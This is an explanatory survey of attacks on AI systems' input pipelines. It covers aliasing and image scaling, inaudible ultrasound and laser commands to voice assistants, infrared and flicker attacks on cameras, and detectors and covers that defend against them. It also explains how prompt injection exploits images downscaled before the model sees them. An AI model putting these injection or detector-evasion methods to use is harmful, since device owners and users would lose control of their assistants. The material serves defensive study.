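# Sensor front ends, resampling and tokenizers as an attack surface of AI systems

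## What happens to an input before the model receives it

The front end of an AI system is everything between the outside world and the first layer of the model. In a voice assistant, it includes the microphone, the circuits behind it, the converter that turns voltage into numbers, and the software that filters and reformats those numbers. In a chatbot that takes only typed text, it is little more than a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units the model accepts. Engineers call the software part of the front end preprocessing.

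Each of these steps discards some information, usually for good reason. Models need inputs in a fixed form, and much of what a sensor picks up is useless to them. But a person who checks an input checks the original, such as the sound in the room, the full-size photograph or the sentence on the screen, while the model computes on what is left after processing. Security researchers treat this difference as an attack surface, meaning a set of places where an outsider can make a system go wrong.

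### A command, a photograph and a sentence

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a "systematization of knowledge" paper on sensor security, breaks a typical sensor into parts that apply directly to a smart speaker. When someone asks the speaker to turn on the lights, a transducer turns air pressure into a weak voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, a filter removes frequencies the device doesn't need, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the result into numbers.

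The chapter *ADC and DAC* in *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing* distinguishes two ways an analog-to-digital converter loses information. Sampling records the voltage at regular intervals and ignores what the signal does in between. Quantization then rounds each measurement to a whole number of steps, so in the chapter's 12-bit example, 2.56000 volts and 2.56001 volts both become 2560.

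*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic speech-recognition pipeline. One program picks out the stretches that contain speech, and another removes high frequencies. The system then cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame, it computes which frequencies are present, regroups them on a scale modelled on human hearing, takes logarithms, and keeps only the components that carry most of the information. Systems that feed sound to a general-purpose model can process it more crudely. According to an April 2025 version of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, Gemini reduces audio to 16 Kbps, merges all channels into one, and represents each second as 32 tokens (short units of model input). Merging the channels removes most of the information in a stereo recording about where a voice came from.

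A photograph starts as light on a grid of sensitive cells. The camera's processor works out colours, suppresses noise and usually compresses the file with a lossy codec, a method of compressing and restoring data that discards some of it. The image is then resized, often with a large loss of detail. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues) lists input sizes of 224 by 224 pixels for the image classifier VGG19 and 299 by 299 for Inception V3 and V4. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 239 pixels for every one that VGG19 receives. Newer models that handle both images and text often shrink images less. One of the systems examined in *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) cuts the picture into nine tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole, and some other designs pass images on at their native size.

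Typed text goes through the fewest steps before it reaches the model. The keyboard produces a code for each character, and the tokenizer converts the string of codes into a sequence of tokens, which are entries in the model's fixed vocabulary that usually stand for a word or part of a word. Each token is an integer, and the model's first layer looks up a list of numbers for it. Older text classifiers discarded much more of the text. Quiring (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, lists converting to lower case, stripping word endings and removing very common words. A modern tokenizer generally keeps enough information to rebuild the text, but not its appearance. Two letters from different alphabets can look identical on screen but have different codes, and the model receives only tokens made from those codes.

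### Sampling, and tones that were never there

The sampling rate is the number of measurements kept per second of sound, or per unit of length in an image. Under the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem, sampling preserves a signal fully only if the signal contains no frequencies above half the sampling rate, a threshold called the Nyquist limit. For sound sampled 8,000 times a second, the limit is 4 kHz, or 4,000 cycles a second.

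Frequencies above the limit do not simply vanish. Take a pure 5 kHz tone and sample it 8,000 times a second with no filter in front. Between one sample and the next, the wave moves through 5/8 of a cycle, or 225 degrees. A 3 kHz tone would move through 3/8 of a cycle, or 135 degrees. Turning 225 degrees one way ends at the same place as turning 135 degrees the other way, and a cosine wave has the same height for both:

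| Sample | 5 kHz: angle | 5 kHz: height | 3 kHz: angle | 3 kHz: height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 225° | −0.71 | 135° | −0.71 |
| 2 | 450° | 0 | 270° | 0 |
| 3 | 675° | 0.71 | 405° | 0.71 |
| 4 | 900° | −1 | 540° | −1 |

When sampled at 8 kHz, a 5 kHz tone and a 3 kHz tone produce identical samples, because cos(2π · 5n/8) = cos(2πn − 2π · 3n/8) = cos(2π · 3n/8) for any whole number n. Anyone who plays back the recording of the 5 kHz tone will therefore hear 3 kHz. If the wave had started as a sine, the copy would be upside down but still at 3 kHz. This effect, in which a fast pattern sampled too sparsely appears as a slower one, is called aliasing.

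Xiao and colleagues give the general rule that a frequency f sampled at rate fₛ appears at |f − k·fₛ|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/fₛ. For a 5 kHz tone sampled at 8 kHz, 5/8 rounds to 1, so the tone appears at |5 − 8| = 3 kHz. Tones at 11 kHz, 13 kHz and infinitely many other frequencies also appear at 3 kHz. *ADC and DAC* points out that it is impossible to tell from the samples which one was in the room.

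An anti-aliasing filter removes detail too fine for the sampling rate. As the table shows, it must act before sampling because afterwards the false 3 kHz tone is indistinguishable from the true 3 kHz part of someone's voice, and software that deletes one deletes the other. In a microphone, the first such filter has to be an electronic circuit ahead of the converter. When software later downsamples a digital recording or image, the filter can also be software because the finer data still exist, but it must run before the program discards any of them.

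Real circuits do this job imperfectly. The textbook gives the example of a system that takes 10,000 samples a second and must weaken everything above 5 kHz by a factor of 100. Even with an eight-pole Chebyshev filter, the steepest of the three types it compares, the cutoff has to sit at 3.7 kHz, so the band between 3.7 and 5 kHz is wasted. That much weakening is reasonable for stray noise but less reassuring against an attacker who chooses how loud the unwanted signal is, because a filter divides a signal by some factor and never reduces it to zero. Xiao and colleagues list this imperfect cutoff among the weaknesses that attacks on sensors have exploited. Circuits can also be nonlinear, meaning that their output is not proportional to their input, and this can create new frequencies inside the permitted band before the signal reaches the filter.

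### Two ways the chain can go wrong

The whole journey can be written as a chain of functions. If x is the input in the world and Φ₁, Φ₂, …, Φₙ are the steps in order, the model receives

z = Φ(x) = Φₙ(…Φ₂(Φ₁(x))…).

P(x) denotes what a person perceives in the same input. Ideally, Φ and P would distinguish between the same inputs, at least where the difference matters to the task. They can differ in two ways.

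The first is a *collision*, where P(a) ≠ P(b) but Φ(a) = Φ(b), so a person can tell the two inputs apart and the model cannot. Collisions must exist, because a 12-megapixel colour photograph consists of 36 million numbers and a VGG19 input of about 150,000, so a vast number of photographs have to share each model input. Most collisions are harmless and in a sense intended, since the front end is there to ignore sensor noise and other trivia. A collision is harmful when the difference between the inputs changes the right answer.

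If two inputs become identical at some step, every later step performs the same computation on the same numbers. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove a theorem about this for pairs of images with opposite correct answers to the same question. If preprocessing makes the two images identical, any system that works only from the preprocessed version scores exactly 50% on the pair. Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and an instruction to look again don't improve the score. Only going back to the original image, or getting new information about it, can help. They built 45 such pairs for three vision-language systems and compared the models' scores on 18 of them. In all 18 pairs, the two scores were identical.

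The result depends on the original image having no second path into the model. For the most common resizing method, all the pairs successfully constructed in the paper required reducing the image by a whole-number ratio, and ordinary photographs are rarely a suitable size. Nobody yet knows how many everyday visual errors arise this way, and the paper does not measure this.

The other disagreement is a *split*, where P(a) = P(b) but Φ(a) ≠ Φ(b). Two inputs look or sound the same to a person but reach the model as different data. Splits arise because front ends respond to differences that people don't perceive. Human hearing stops at about 20 kHz, but many microphones respond well above that. Splits also occur in purely digital text, where visually identical strings of Unicode, the standard character code, can produce different token sequences. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite this as the reverse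 of their own case.

For hardware, Xiao and colleagues trace the cause to the difference between the function a component should compute, f(x), and the one it does compute, f′(x) + g(z). (Their z is a stray physical signal, unrelated to the model input above.) The f′ term covers signals of the right kind but outside the intended range, such as ultrasound at a microphone, and the g term covers signals of the wrong kind, such as laser light that a microphone registers as sound. In *SoK*, another systematization paper, Yan, Shin and colleagues note that established models express a sensor's reliability through transfer functions, which are formulas that relate output to input. Reliability under normal conditions is a weaker requirement than correct behaviour on inputs chosen by an attacker.

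An attacker usually wants both disagreements at once. In an image-scaling attack, for instance, an image looks to a person like a harmless picture S but matches a different picture T after downscaling, so it splits from S and collides with T.

### How this differs from an adversarial example

Adversarial examples are probably the best-known attack on AI. For example, adding faint noise to a picture of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as modified samples that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. They exploit a weakness in what the model learned. The attacker usually finds the right noise through a search guided by the responses of the model or a substitute model.

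Front-end attacks change the input before the model receives it, so the model can classify what it receives correctly and still be wrong about the original. Quiring and colleagues point out that attacks on image scaling need no knowledge of the model or its training data and would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example. Training a model to be more robust, the usual remedy for adversarial examples, therefore doesn't stop scaling attacks. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found a similar contrast in the speech recognizers of the time. Attacks on the feature-extraction step transferred between systems fairly easily, while adversarial audio from gradient-based search almost never did, even between two copies of one system trained separately on the same data with the same settings.

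The same paper overstated the difference between audio and images when it held that hand-written preprocessing set audio apart because image classifiers almost always work directly on raw pixels. Quiring and colleagues' work on resizing shows that image preprocessing can be attacked too.

Preprocessing can also weaken attacks. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared attackers who could alter the data after the preprocessing filters with attackers who could only alter it before, and in the second case the filters sharply reduced the effect of all four attacks tested. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) likewise reports that adversarial examples made on a substitute model did less damage once each target's normal preprocessing was restored. However, a little blurring or resizing may not stop an adaptive attacker,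 who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) describes how attackers with full knowledge can break learned preprocessing defences. Success against attackers unaware of a defence is therefore only weak evidence that it works.

NIST observes that no one has information-theoretic security proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. A resizing routine, by contrast, is a short, fixed piece of arithmetic that people can analyse completely, so Quiring and colleagues were optimistic about other kinds of preprocessing. Their optimism fits software better than sensors. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, argue that the conversion of a physical quantity into an analogue signal "fundamentally cannot be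 authenticated", because nothing in the voltage proves what caused it.

### What an attacker knows and controls

How much of this matters for a product depends on what access an attacker has. Someone near the device can aim sound, light or radio waves at its sensors, and so can reach every step of the chain, including the analogue circuits. Most studies of such attacks assume that the attacker cannot touch the target but has studied an identical unit or read its documentation. Even then, distance, background noise and imperfect loudspeakers ruin many attacks that work in theory.

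Someone who can upload a file bypasses the sensor and its analogue filter and supplies exact numbers. Abdullah and colleagues rate this as the easiest route for hostile audio, well ahead of playing it through the air or over a telephone line, where compression and lost packets damage it. An uploader also picks the file's format and dimensions, so an attacker can choose a vulnerable image size even though ordinary photographs seldom have one. Someone limited to typing text can reach only the tokenizer and any character cleanup before it.

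An attacker's knowledge of a system varies independently of their access to it. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little more than the task it performs, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between. Attacks on the front end tend to require less knowledge than attacks on the model. For an image-scaling attack, it is enough to know the scaling algorithm and the output size. Keeping the algorithm secret protects very little because common software libraries offer only a handful.

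The attacker also need not be the user. An assistant that reads web pages, emails and screenshots processes material from strangers, who can hide instructions in it. In prompt injection, the model follows these instructions as if its user had given them. NIST lists the indirect form among the main classes of attack on generative AI. Prompt injection does not require a flaw in the front end, since plain words in a long document may be enough, but a mismatch between Φ and P makes it much harder to catch. For example, a user may check a forwarded screenshot at full size before giving it to an assistant, but the assistant may process a smaller version.

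## Microphones that record commands people cannot hear

In 2017, two research groups published attacks in which phones and smart speakers carried out spoken commands that nobody nearby could hear. The attackers sent the commands as ultrasound, above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing, but the microphone still produced an ordinary recording of a voice, which the speech recognizer transcribed correctly. This is a split in the sense of the previous section, because the model can tell the hidden command from silence and a person can't.

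Phones and smart speakers already contain a filter against ultrasound. The attacks succeed even when that filter works, because it comes after the microphone and amplifier, which have already produced a copy of the command at audible frequencies.

### Membrane, amplifier, filter, converter

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) describes the path of a sound through the kind of microphone most phones use. Air pressure bends a thin membrane next to a fixed, perforated plate. The pair holds a nearly constant electric charge, so the voltage changes with the gap between them. The signal then passes through an amplifier, a low-pass filter and a converter, as in the previous section. The filter removes most of what lies above 20 kHz, and the converter typically measures the voltage 44,100 times a second.

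An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant and does nothing else. Real ones deviate a little, and the usual approximation adds a squared term:

output = a·s + b·s²

Here s is the incoming signal, and b is much smaller than a, so the second term hardly matters for ordinary speech. Roy, Shen and colleagues, in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, a 2018 paper, work out what it does to two ultrasonic tones at 38 and 40 kHz. Write A for 2π·38t and B for 2π·40t, with t in milliseconds. The input is cos A + cos B, and its square is

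(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(B − A).

Each term on the right is a frequency that was not in the input:

| Frequency at the amplifier's output | Source | Strength | After the low-pass filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 kHz | a·s | a | gone |
| 40 kHz | a·s | a | gone |
| 76 kHz | b·s² | b/2 | gone |
| 80 kHz | b·s² | b/2 | gone |
| 78 kHz (the sum) | b·s² | b | gone |
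| 2 kHz (the difference) | b·s² | b | still there |
| 0 (a constant offset) | b·s² | b | still there, but silent |

The air contains no 2 kHz tone, but by the time the signal reaches the low-pass filter, the wire carries a real 2 kHz voltage, in the middle of the speech range. That filter, which sits just ahead of the converter, prevents aliasing but acts too late to prevent this. As with an aliased tone, a filter that removed the 2 kHz voltage would also remove the same part of everyone's voice. Any later digital filter has the same problem and less information, because the low-pass filter has already removed the 38 and 40 kHz tones, which were the clearest evidence of something odd.

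Ultrasound can carry a whole voice in a similar way. Each frequency in the voice becomes a difference between ultrasonic frequencies, and the squaring turns these differences back into speech, though it is rougher than the original. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the word "Hey". They compared the features that a recognizer would extract from the original sound with those from two recordings of it. On a standard measure of distortion, the recording of ordinary playback scored 3.1 and the recording made through ultrasound scored 7.6. Recognizers can usually process speech that scores below 8, so the ultrasound recording was poor but usable.

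It is less clear which part causes the distortion. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *METAGUARDIAN*, attribute it to the amplifier, while Roy and colleagues also include the membrane. Zhang and colleagues found the false tone at the microphone's output, before the separate preamplifier, in both a modern chip and an older type taken from a headphone. But microphone chips usually contain their own small amplifier, so an amplifier could still be the cause. This matters for defence because, if the membrane itself distorts the sound, no electronic filter can come early enough, and the ultrasound has to be blocked before it reaches the microphone.

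### From two centimetres to nine metres

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device and seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. Inaudible commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. The greatest distance at which a device recognized every word correctly was 175 cm for an iPhone 4s and 165 cm for an Amazon Echo, but only 10 cm for the Audi and 4 cm for an iPhone 6s. According to the paper's text, the commands worked on all the hardware, but in its results table the iPhone 6 Plus woke up only at 2 cm and never carried out a command.

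The iPhones all ran Siri on similar versions of iOS, so most of that spread must come from their microphones and circuits. Two iPhone SEs with the same specification gave similar results, 30 and 21 cm. An attacker can therefore learn a lot about a target phone by buying the same model.

*Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reports longer distances in a closed meeting room. An Android phone carried out all 50 inaudible commands from 3 metres away, and an Amazon Echo carried out 40 of 50 from 2 metres. Song and Mittal attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone, an early hint that a physical cover helps against these attacks.

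They also found that about 2.6 times the power gave 1.6 times the range on the phone, so range grew roughly as the square root of power. One would expect this if the microphone needs a fixed strength of ultrasound and sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance. An attacker would then need four times the power to double the range.

A second difficulty is that loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so one that plays ultrasound loudly enough also produces the audible command, which gives the attack away. Roy and colleagues confirmed this by having five volunteers rate what they heard at marked points in a building. They then avoided the problem with a different arrangement of loudspeakers, which kept the leaked sound 5 to 10 decibels below the threshold of hearing. In tests with 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to smartphones, against 130 kinds of background noise, the Echo activated half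 the time at 24 feet (7.3 metres). The maximum range was 27 feet (8.2 metres) for Siri and 30 feet (9.1 metres) for Samsung's assistant.

The attack worked from outside a house with the windows open but failed with the doors and windows closed. Roy and colleagues suspected that insufficient power caused the failure but left the question open. The range of such attacks has since grown, and Ning and colleagues report complete success at 19.8 metres for a later version of DolphinAttack.

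### Loudspeakers people already own, and tabletops

All of these attacks needed somebody to bring a suitable loudspeaker close to the victim. Zhang and colleagues built a portable version around a phone, but it reached only 27 cm. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) removed the need to bring a loudspeaker. According to the project's page, NUIT uses sound between 16 and 20 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. The sound can reach the victim over the internet as part of a clip. When the victim's device plays the clip, the assistant on that device or on another one nearby responds.

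Zhang and colleagues expected frequencies this low to fail because the microphone's filter lets them through, so they remain in the recording alongside the recovered speech and should confuse the recognizer. This interference does not reliably stop attacks, since Ning and colleagues cite a success rate of over 80% at 3.8 metres for NUIT. People are more likely to hear this band than true ultrasound, and children can often hear part of it.

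Ultrasound also travels through solids, so it can get around obstacles that block it in air. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker has hidden a small transmitter under a table on which the victim later puts a phone. Different frequencies travel through a tabletop at different speeds, which smears the command. SurfingAttack, an earlier attack of this kind, did not correct for this. Liu and colleagues did, and compared the two attacks on six phones. Their attack's median rate of waking the assistant was above 89.8% on every phone, against at most 74% for SurfingAttack, and its median rate of getting a command carried out was above 82.8%.

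Half of the commands still worked at 113 to 158 cm, depending on the table's material, compared with 45 to 110 cm for SurfingAttack. Objects on the table made little difference, though the same objects interfered badly with DolphinAttack. The table's thickness mattered more, and with a stronger signal, the success rate on wooden boards fell from 84% at 10 mm to about a third at 20 mm.

### Light that the microphone registers as sound

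In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) found that microphones respond to light as well as to sound. Varying the brightness of a laser aimed at a microphone changes the microphone's output as a sound would, so a beam whose brightness follows the waveform of speech produces a recording of speech.

Sugawara and colleagues used a beam of light to control products that run Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal, at distances of up to 110 metres and from a separate building. According to the project's page, the beam works through glass windows, whereas a closed window stopped Roy and colleagues' attack. The injected commands could open smart locks and locate, unlock and start some vehicles. In a later poster, the team reported more than 17 affected systems and gave a preliminary explanation that combines several effects of light on the microphone's electronics and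 membrane. Engineers therefore have to design defences without a complete model of how microphones respond to light, although two terms of a power series explain much of their response to ultrasound.

### What holds these attacks back

Every result above comes from a demonstration by researchers, mostly with a device in a known position. The obstacles differ from route to route:

| Work | Route | Longest reach, with success there | Main obstacle |
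| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues (DolphinAttack) | Ultrasound in air | 1.75 m, every word recognized | Large differences between devices |
| Song and Mittal | Ultrasound in air | 3 m, 50 of 50 commands | Power of the loudspeaker |
| Roy and colleagues | Ultrasound in air | 7.3 m for an Echo, half of attempts | Closed doors and windows |
| Xia and colleagues | Near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers | 3.8 m, over 80% (as Ning and colleagues cite it) | Some people can hear the band |
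| Liu and colleagues | Ultrasound through a tabletop | 1.58 m, half of commands | Access to the table beforehand |
| Sugawara and colleagues | Laser light | 110 m | Clear line of sight to the microphone |

Background noise also limits the attack, especially for longer commands. Zhang and colleagues played recorded background sounds around an Apple Watch. It recognized "Hey Siri" every time with office or café noise and in 90% of attempts with street noise. Recognition of "Turn on airplane mode" fell from 100% with office noise to 80% with café noise and 30% with street noise. An alert owner may also notice the device light up or answer aloud.

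Speaker recognition offers limited protection. In 2017, Siri checked for the owner's voice only in the wake phrase and then accepted commands from anyone, and synthetic voices sometimes passed that check. The Echo did not check the speaker's voice at all.

A voice assistant built on a large language model listens through the same kind of microphone, so the same route reaches it.

### Removing ultrasound before the amplifier

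The direct remedy is to remove the ultrasound before anything nonlinear acts on it. Zhang and colleagues proposed microphones that suppress everything above the audible range. For existing microphones, they suggested adding a circuit before the low-pass filter, where the ultrasound is still present, to recognize a hidden command and subtract it. Roy and colleagues considered defence easy if one could change the hardware, since a second microphone sensitive to ultrasound would detect the attack in the air.

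Ning and colleagues are more pessimistic about filters ahead of the amplifier. Built-in microphones are sealed inside proprietary chips, circuit designs vary between devices, and an external filter would need its own sensor and power supply. These obstacles prevent an owner or a third party from retrofitting such a filter, but they matter less to a manufacturer choosing the microphone for its next model. The stronger objection for a manufacturer is that some devices use ultrasound to detect gestures or sense how near someone is, and a filter could disable those features.

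### Looking for traces of the squaring

Most research has gone into software that examines the finished recording, because software can in principle reach devices already sold. It relies on a side effect of the squaring. If v is the hidden voice command, Roy and colleagues show that the microphone records

r = c·(1 + 2v + v²),

where c is a small constant. The recognizer responds to the 2v. The v² term is an extra that ordinary speech doesn't produce. It puts energy below 50 Hz, where human voices have almost none, and this energy rises and falls in step with the voice. Since v² is never negative, it also pushes the peaks of the waveform upwards, so that the recording looks lopsided.

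Low-frequency energy alone proved a poor test, because fans, air conditioners and wind produce it too. Roy and colleagues therefore combined it with the other two signs in a detector called LipRead. They evaluated it on 12 hours of recordings, 5 of human commands and 7 of attacks. It detected 99% of the attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (the paper's introduction gives 98% and 97%). Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained a simple classifier that got all 14 test recordings right. This is weak evidence, because the recordings all contained the same two words and the training set had only ten examples.

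Roy and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who know about it. They argue that such an attacker can add noise to hide the link between the low-frequency energy and the voice, but the noise raises that energy, which is itself suspicious. Detection held up across thousands of manipulated signals, though they acknowledged that they had no proof.

The caution was justified. *EarArray*, a 2021 paper by Zhang, Ji and colleagues that shares three authors with *DolphinAttack*, cites later work reporting that an attacker can conceal all three traces. LipRead can also miss attacks that don't conceal them. Roy and colleagues had said that their classifier needed no training for each device, but *EarArray* reports the lopsided waveform on a Samsung phone and not on two iPhones. Ning and colleagues recorded one command 30 times on each of several newer devices and found that the three measures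 differed between devices by up to 17%, 22% and 81%. LipRead then accepted attacks as genuine on some phones, including the iPhone 14 Pro and the Pixel 8 Pro. Ning and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but the two teams used different methods and both found that the traces vary between devices. This makes physical sense, because the traces come from imperfections in a device's circuit, and those differ from one device to another.

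### Comparing several microphones

EarArray avoids this dependence by using the way sound bends around objects. A 500 Hz tone has a wavelength of about 69 cm, so it bends easily around a smart speaker 10 cm wide and reaches all sides at similar strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, and the speaker casts an acoustic shadow. The recovered command sounds like speech in each microphone, but it is much louder on the side that faces the attacker. EarArray measures how much the loudness differs between microphones and passes the result to a classifier.

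The system was 99% accurate and identified the direction of the attack in at least 97.89% of cases. Nearby walls and obstacles lowered its accuracy by at most a couple of percentage points. Attacks from more than one direction lowered it more, because they even out the loudness. In the worst arrangement, accuracy fell to 91.1% and the system detected only 85.7% of attacks. Roy and colleagues had tried a similar comparison in 2018 and dropped it after defeating it in the same way.

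The prototype's design also favored the method more than real products would. Its five microphones sat on the top and around the sides of a cylinder, whereas the smart speakers that the team surveyed have all their microphones on one flat surface. A phone-sized prototype with three microphones still scored above 96.8%. The team built its own devices because commercial ones do not give access to the separate microphone channels. The team suggests that EarArray could also catch laser attacks, since a beam strikes one microphone and leaves the rest silent. This is plausible, but the paper includes no test of it.

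### Interference and covers

Liu and colleagues point out that an assistant may have carried out a hidden command by the time a detector flags it, and that switching off the microphone in response also stops the owner from giving voice commands. Their own defence constantly plays a faint signal, close to the upper limit of hearing, from the phone's loudspeaker. If a hidden command arrives, the microphone's nonlinearity garbles it by mixing it with this signal. Otherwise, the signal is only faint, high-pitched background noise in the recording. The defence blocked more than 98% of attacks of three kinds from 50 cm away and did not stop the phone from responding to normal speech.

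The tests varied the timing and frequency of the attacks but did not include an attacker who had designed a command to survive the interference. The *EarArray* paper also raises concerns about defences that constantly emit ultrasound, because exposure has been linked to headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and the sound drives away cats and dogs. Liu and colleagues' signal is weak because the loudspeaker sits close to the microphone, but it would run all day.

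MetaGuardian, built by Ning and colleagues, puts the filter outside the device, in a small 3D-printable resin cover with no electronics. Ultrasound resonates and loses its energy in cavities a few millimetres deep, while side channels let speech through. Materials like this, whose shape determines how they affect sound, are called acoustic metamaterials. One cavity normally blocks a band only 1 or 2 kHz wide, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13. Ning and colleagues found that cavities placed in a row a tenth of a millimetre apart interact and block a wider band, so they needed only three. In simulation, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. The false speech depends on the square of the ultrasound's strength, so it weakens faster than the ultrasound does.

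The cover acts on sound before it reaches the membrane, so it works whichever part of the microphone is nonlinear. On nine phones and smart speakers, it stopped every attempt with DolphinAttack, LipRead and NUIT at the longest ranges published for them, and over 93% at half a metre. Normal commands still worked every time. The half-metre result is more informative than the long-range one, because Ning and colleagues compared the latter with success rates from the original studies and used a loudspeaker with half the power of Roy and colleagues'.

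Ning and colleagues play down the remaining failures at close range, arguing that attackers need conspicuous equipment. That isn't true of NUIT, which uses the victim's own loudspeaker, or of a transmitter under a table, which they did not test. They acknowledge that the cover blocks a fixed band, so an attacker who adapts the signal may get past it. They also acknowledge that the cover is bulky and can disrupt features that rely on ultrasound.

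An opaque cover is the obvious defense against lasers. MetaGuardian blocked all the light from a laser pointer at five angles, but the test measured light and did not use actual commands. Fortuna (2019), in *Light Commands*, a blog post that summarizes the laser research, notes that a more powerful beam can overcome a cover.

### What has reached products

The iPhone 6 Plus was the only phone in Zhang and colleagues' tests that largely resisted inaudible commands, and they held it up as a model for other phones. Its resistance may well have been an accident of design, since the iPhone 7 Plus, which Apple released two years later, responded to such commands from 18 cm away.

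Newer devices show little sign of a general fix. The phones on which Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 2025 include the iPhone 13 and Samsung's Galaxy S24, both designed years after the first publications. Ning and colleagues list all nine of their devices as vulnerable to inaudible attacks, including the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot. Any changes manufacturers made to microphones, recognizers or voice checks in the meantime may have shortened the range or made some commands harder to inject, but they did not stop the attacks on these models.

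Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei deny other developers access to the raw audio on their smart speakers, according to Ning and colleagues, partly for good security reasons. A software detector such as LipRead or EarArray can therefore protect those speakers only if the manufacturer installs it.

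## Cameras and the processing inside them

Light entering a digital camera passes through a lens and, in many cameras, an infrared-blocking filter. It then crosses a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters and lands on a grid of light-sensitive cells, which most cameras expose and read one row at a time. The readings travel along a cable or circuit-board track to an image signal processor, usually a specialised circuit built into a larger chip. This processor rebuilds full colour, removes noise, sharpens edges and often merges several exposures into one picture.

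Inaudible voice commands mostly depend on one flaw, the nonlinearity of microphones, but in cameras nearly every step between the lens and the finished picture can make the picture differ from what a bystander sees.

### Infrared light

Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while ordinary camera sensors respond up to about 1,000. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) reports that cameras record this invisible light as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor. An infrared lamp shone on a traffic sign can therefore create a coloured patch in the camera's image while the sign looks normal to a pedestrian.

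A filter in front of the sensor can block infrared light, but car cameras often lack one. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) explains that such filters cost money, weaken vision in low light and make lane markings harder to detect. It names Mobileye and Mercedes among the companies whose systems are sensitive to infrared.

Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto real signs and photographed them with an unfiltered camera. Some patterns were designed to make a classifier mistake one speed limit for another or a stop sign for a speed limit, and others to make a detector miss the sign. They tested ten patterns for each goal. All of them worked indoors, and at least eight of the ten for each goal worked in an outdoor car park. The light falling on the signs averaged about 1,000 lux. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler,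 Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) puts sunset at about 400 lux and a clear midday at more than 30,000, so these results may not hold in bright sunshine.

Kühr and colleagues tested 12 recognition models at distances of up to 20 metres and found that the results depended heavily on distance. In one test, a small infrared pattern on a 30 km/h sign fooled a model in every frame at 10, 15 and 20 metres but in none at 5 metres. An approaching car would then read the sign correctly at close range, but perhaps too late to slow down.

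They also photographed an attacked sign with the same type of sensor, with and without an infrared filter. Two models misread every image taken without the filter and none taken with it. This is strong evidence for the filter as a defence, because it removes the infrared light before the sensor can record it. Software detection is a weaker defence. Their detector looks for the magenta fringe that infrared leaves on this particular sensor. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images, but it caught between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the test.

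Zimmer and colleagues instead count the separate shapes on a sign, because their attack patterns add many shapes. This cut their attack's success rate to 2% for a stationary camera and 25% for a moving one. Both figures are probably optimistic, because they chose the alarm threshold on the same images they used to measure the result. They also needed a different threshold for the moving camera.

### One row at a time

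Most cameras use CMOS sensors, the cheap type found in phones. These usually have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. The bottom row records a slightly later moment than the top row, so fast-moving objects look skewed.

A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice looks steady to a bystander. In the camera, some rows collect light while the lamp is bright and others while it is dim, and the picture gets stripes. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, describe the brightness of a pixel in row y as

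brightness = A + S · g(y)

Here A is the brightness under the room's ordinary light, S is what the flickering lamp would add if it stayed fully on, and g(y) is the lamp's average strength while row y collects light. Stripes appear when g changes from row to row. A long exposure evens out g, because neighbouring rows then collect light over mostly the same period. A global shutter exposes all rows together, so g is the same for the whole picture.

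Sayles and colleagues used this effect to turn lighting into an adversarial example. They lit a coffee mug with a lamp whose flicker they had computed to fool an image classifier, and photographed it from many angles with a Samsung phone. The classifier labelled the mug "perfume" in 84% of the pictures. The attacker cannot choose the wrong label freely, because stripes allow only coarse changes to the image. In simulation, the classifier labelled a street sign "monitor" in 99% of cases, but a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%.

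The attack needs a short exposure and weak surrounding light, but cameras on automatic exposure lengthen it in dim rooms. Sayles and colleagues had fixed their camera at a short exposure, so a phone on automatic would often be a harder target.

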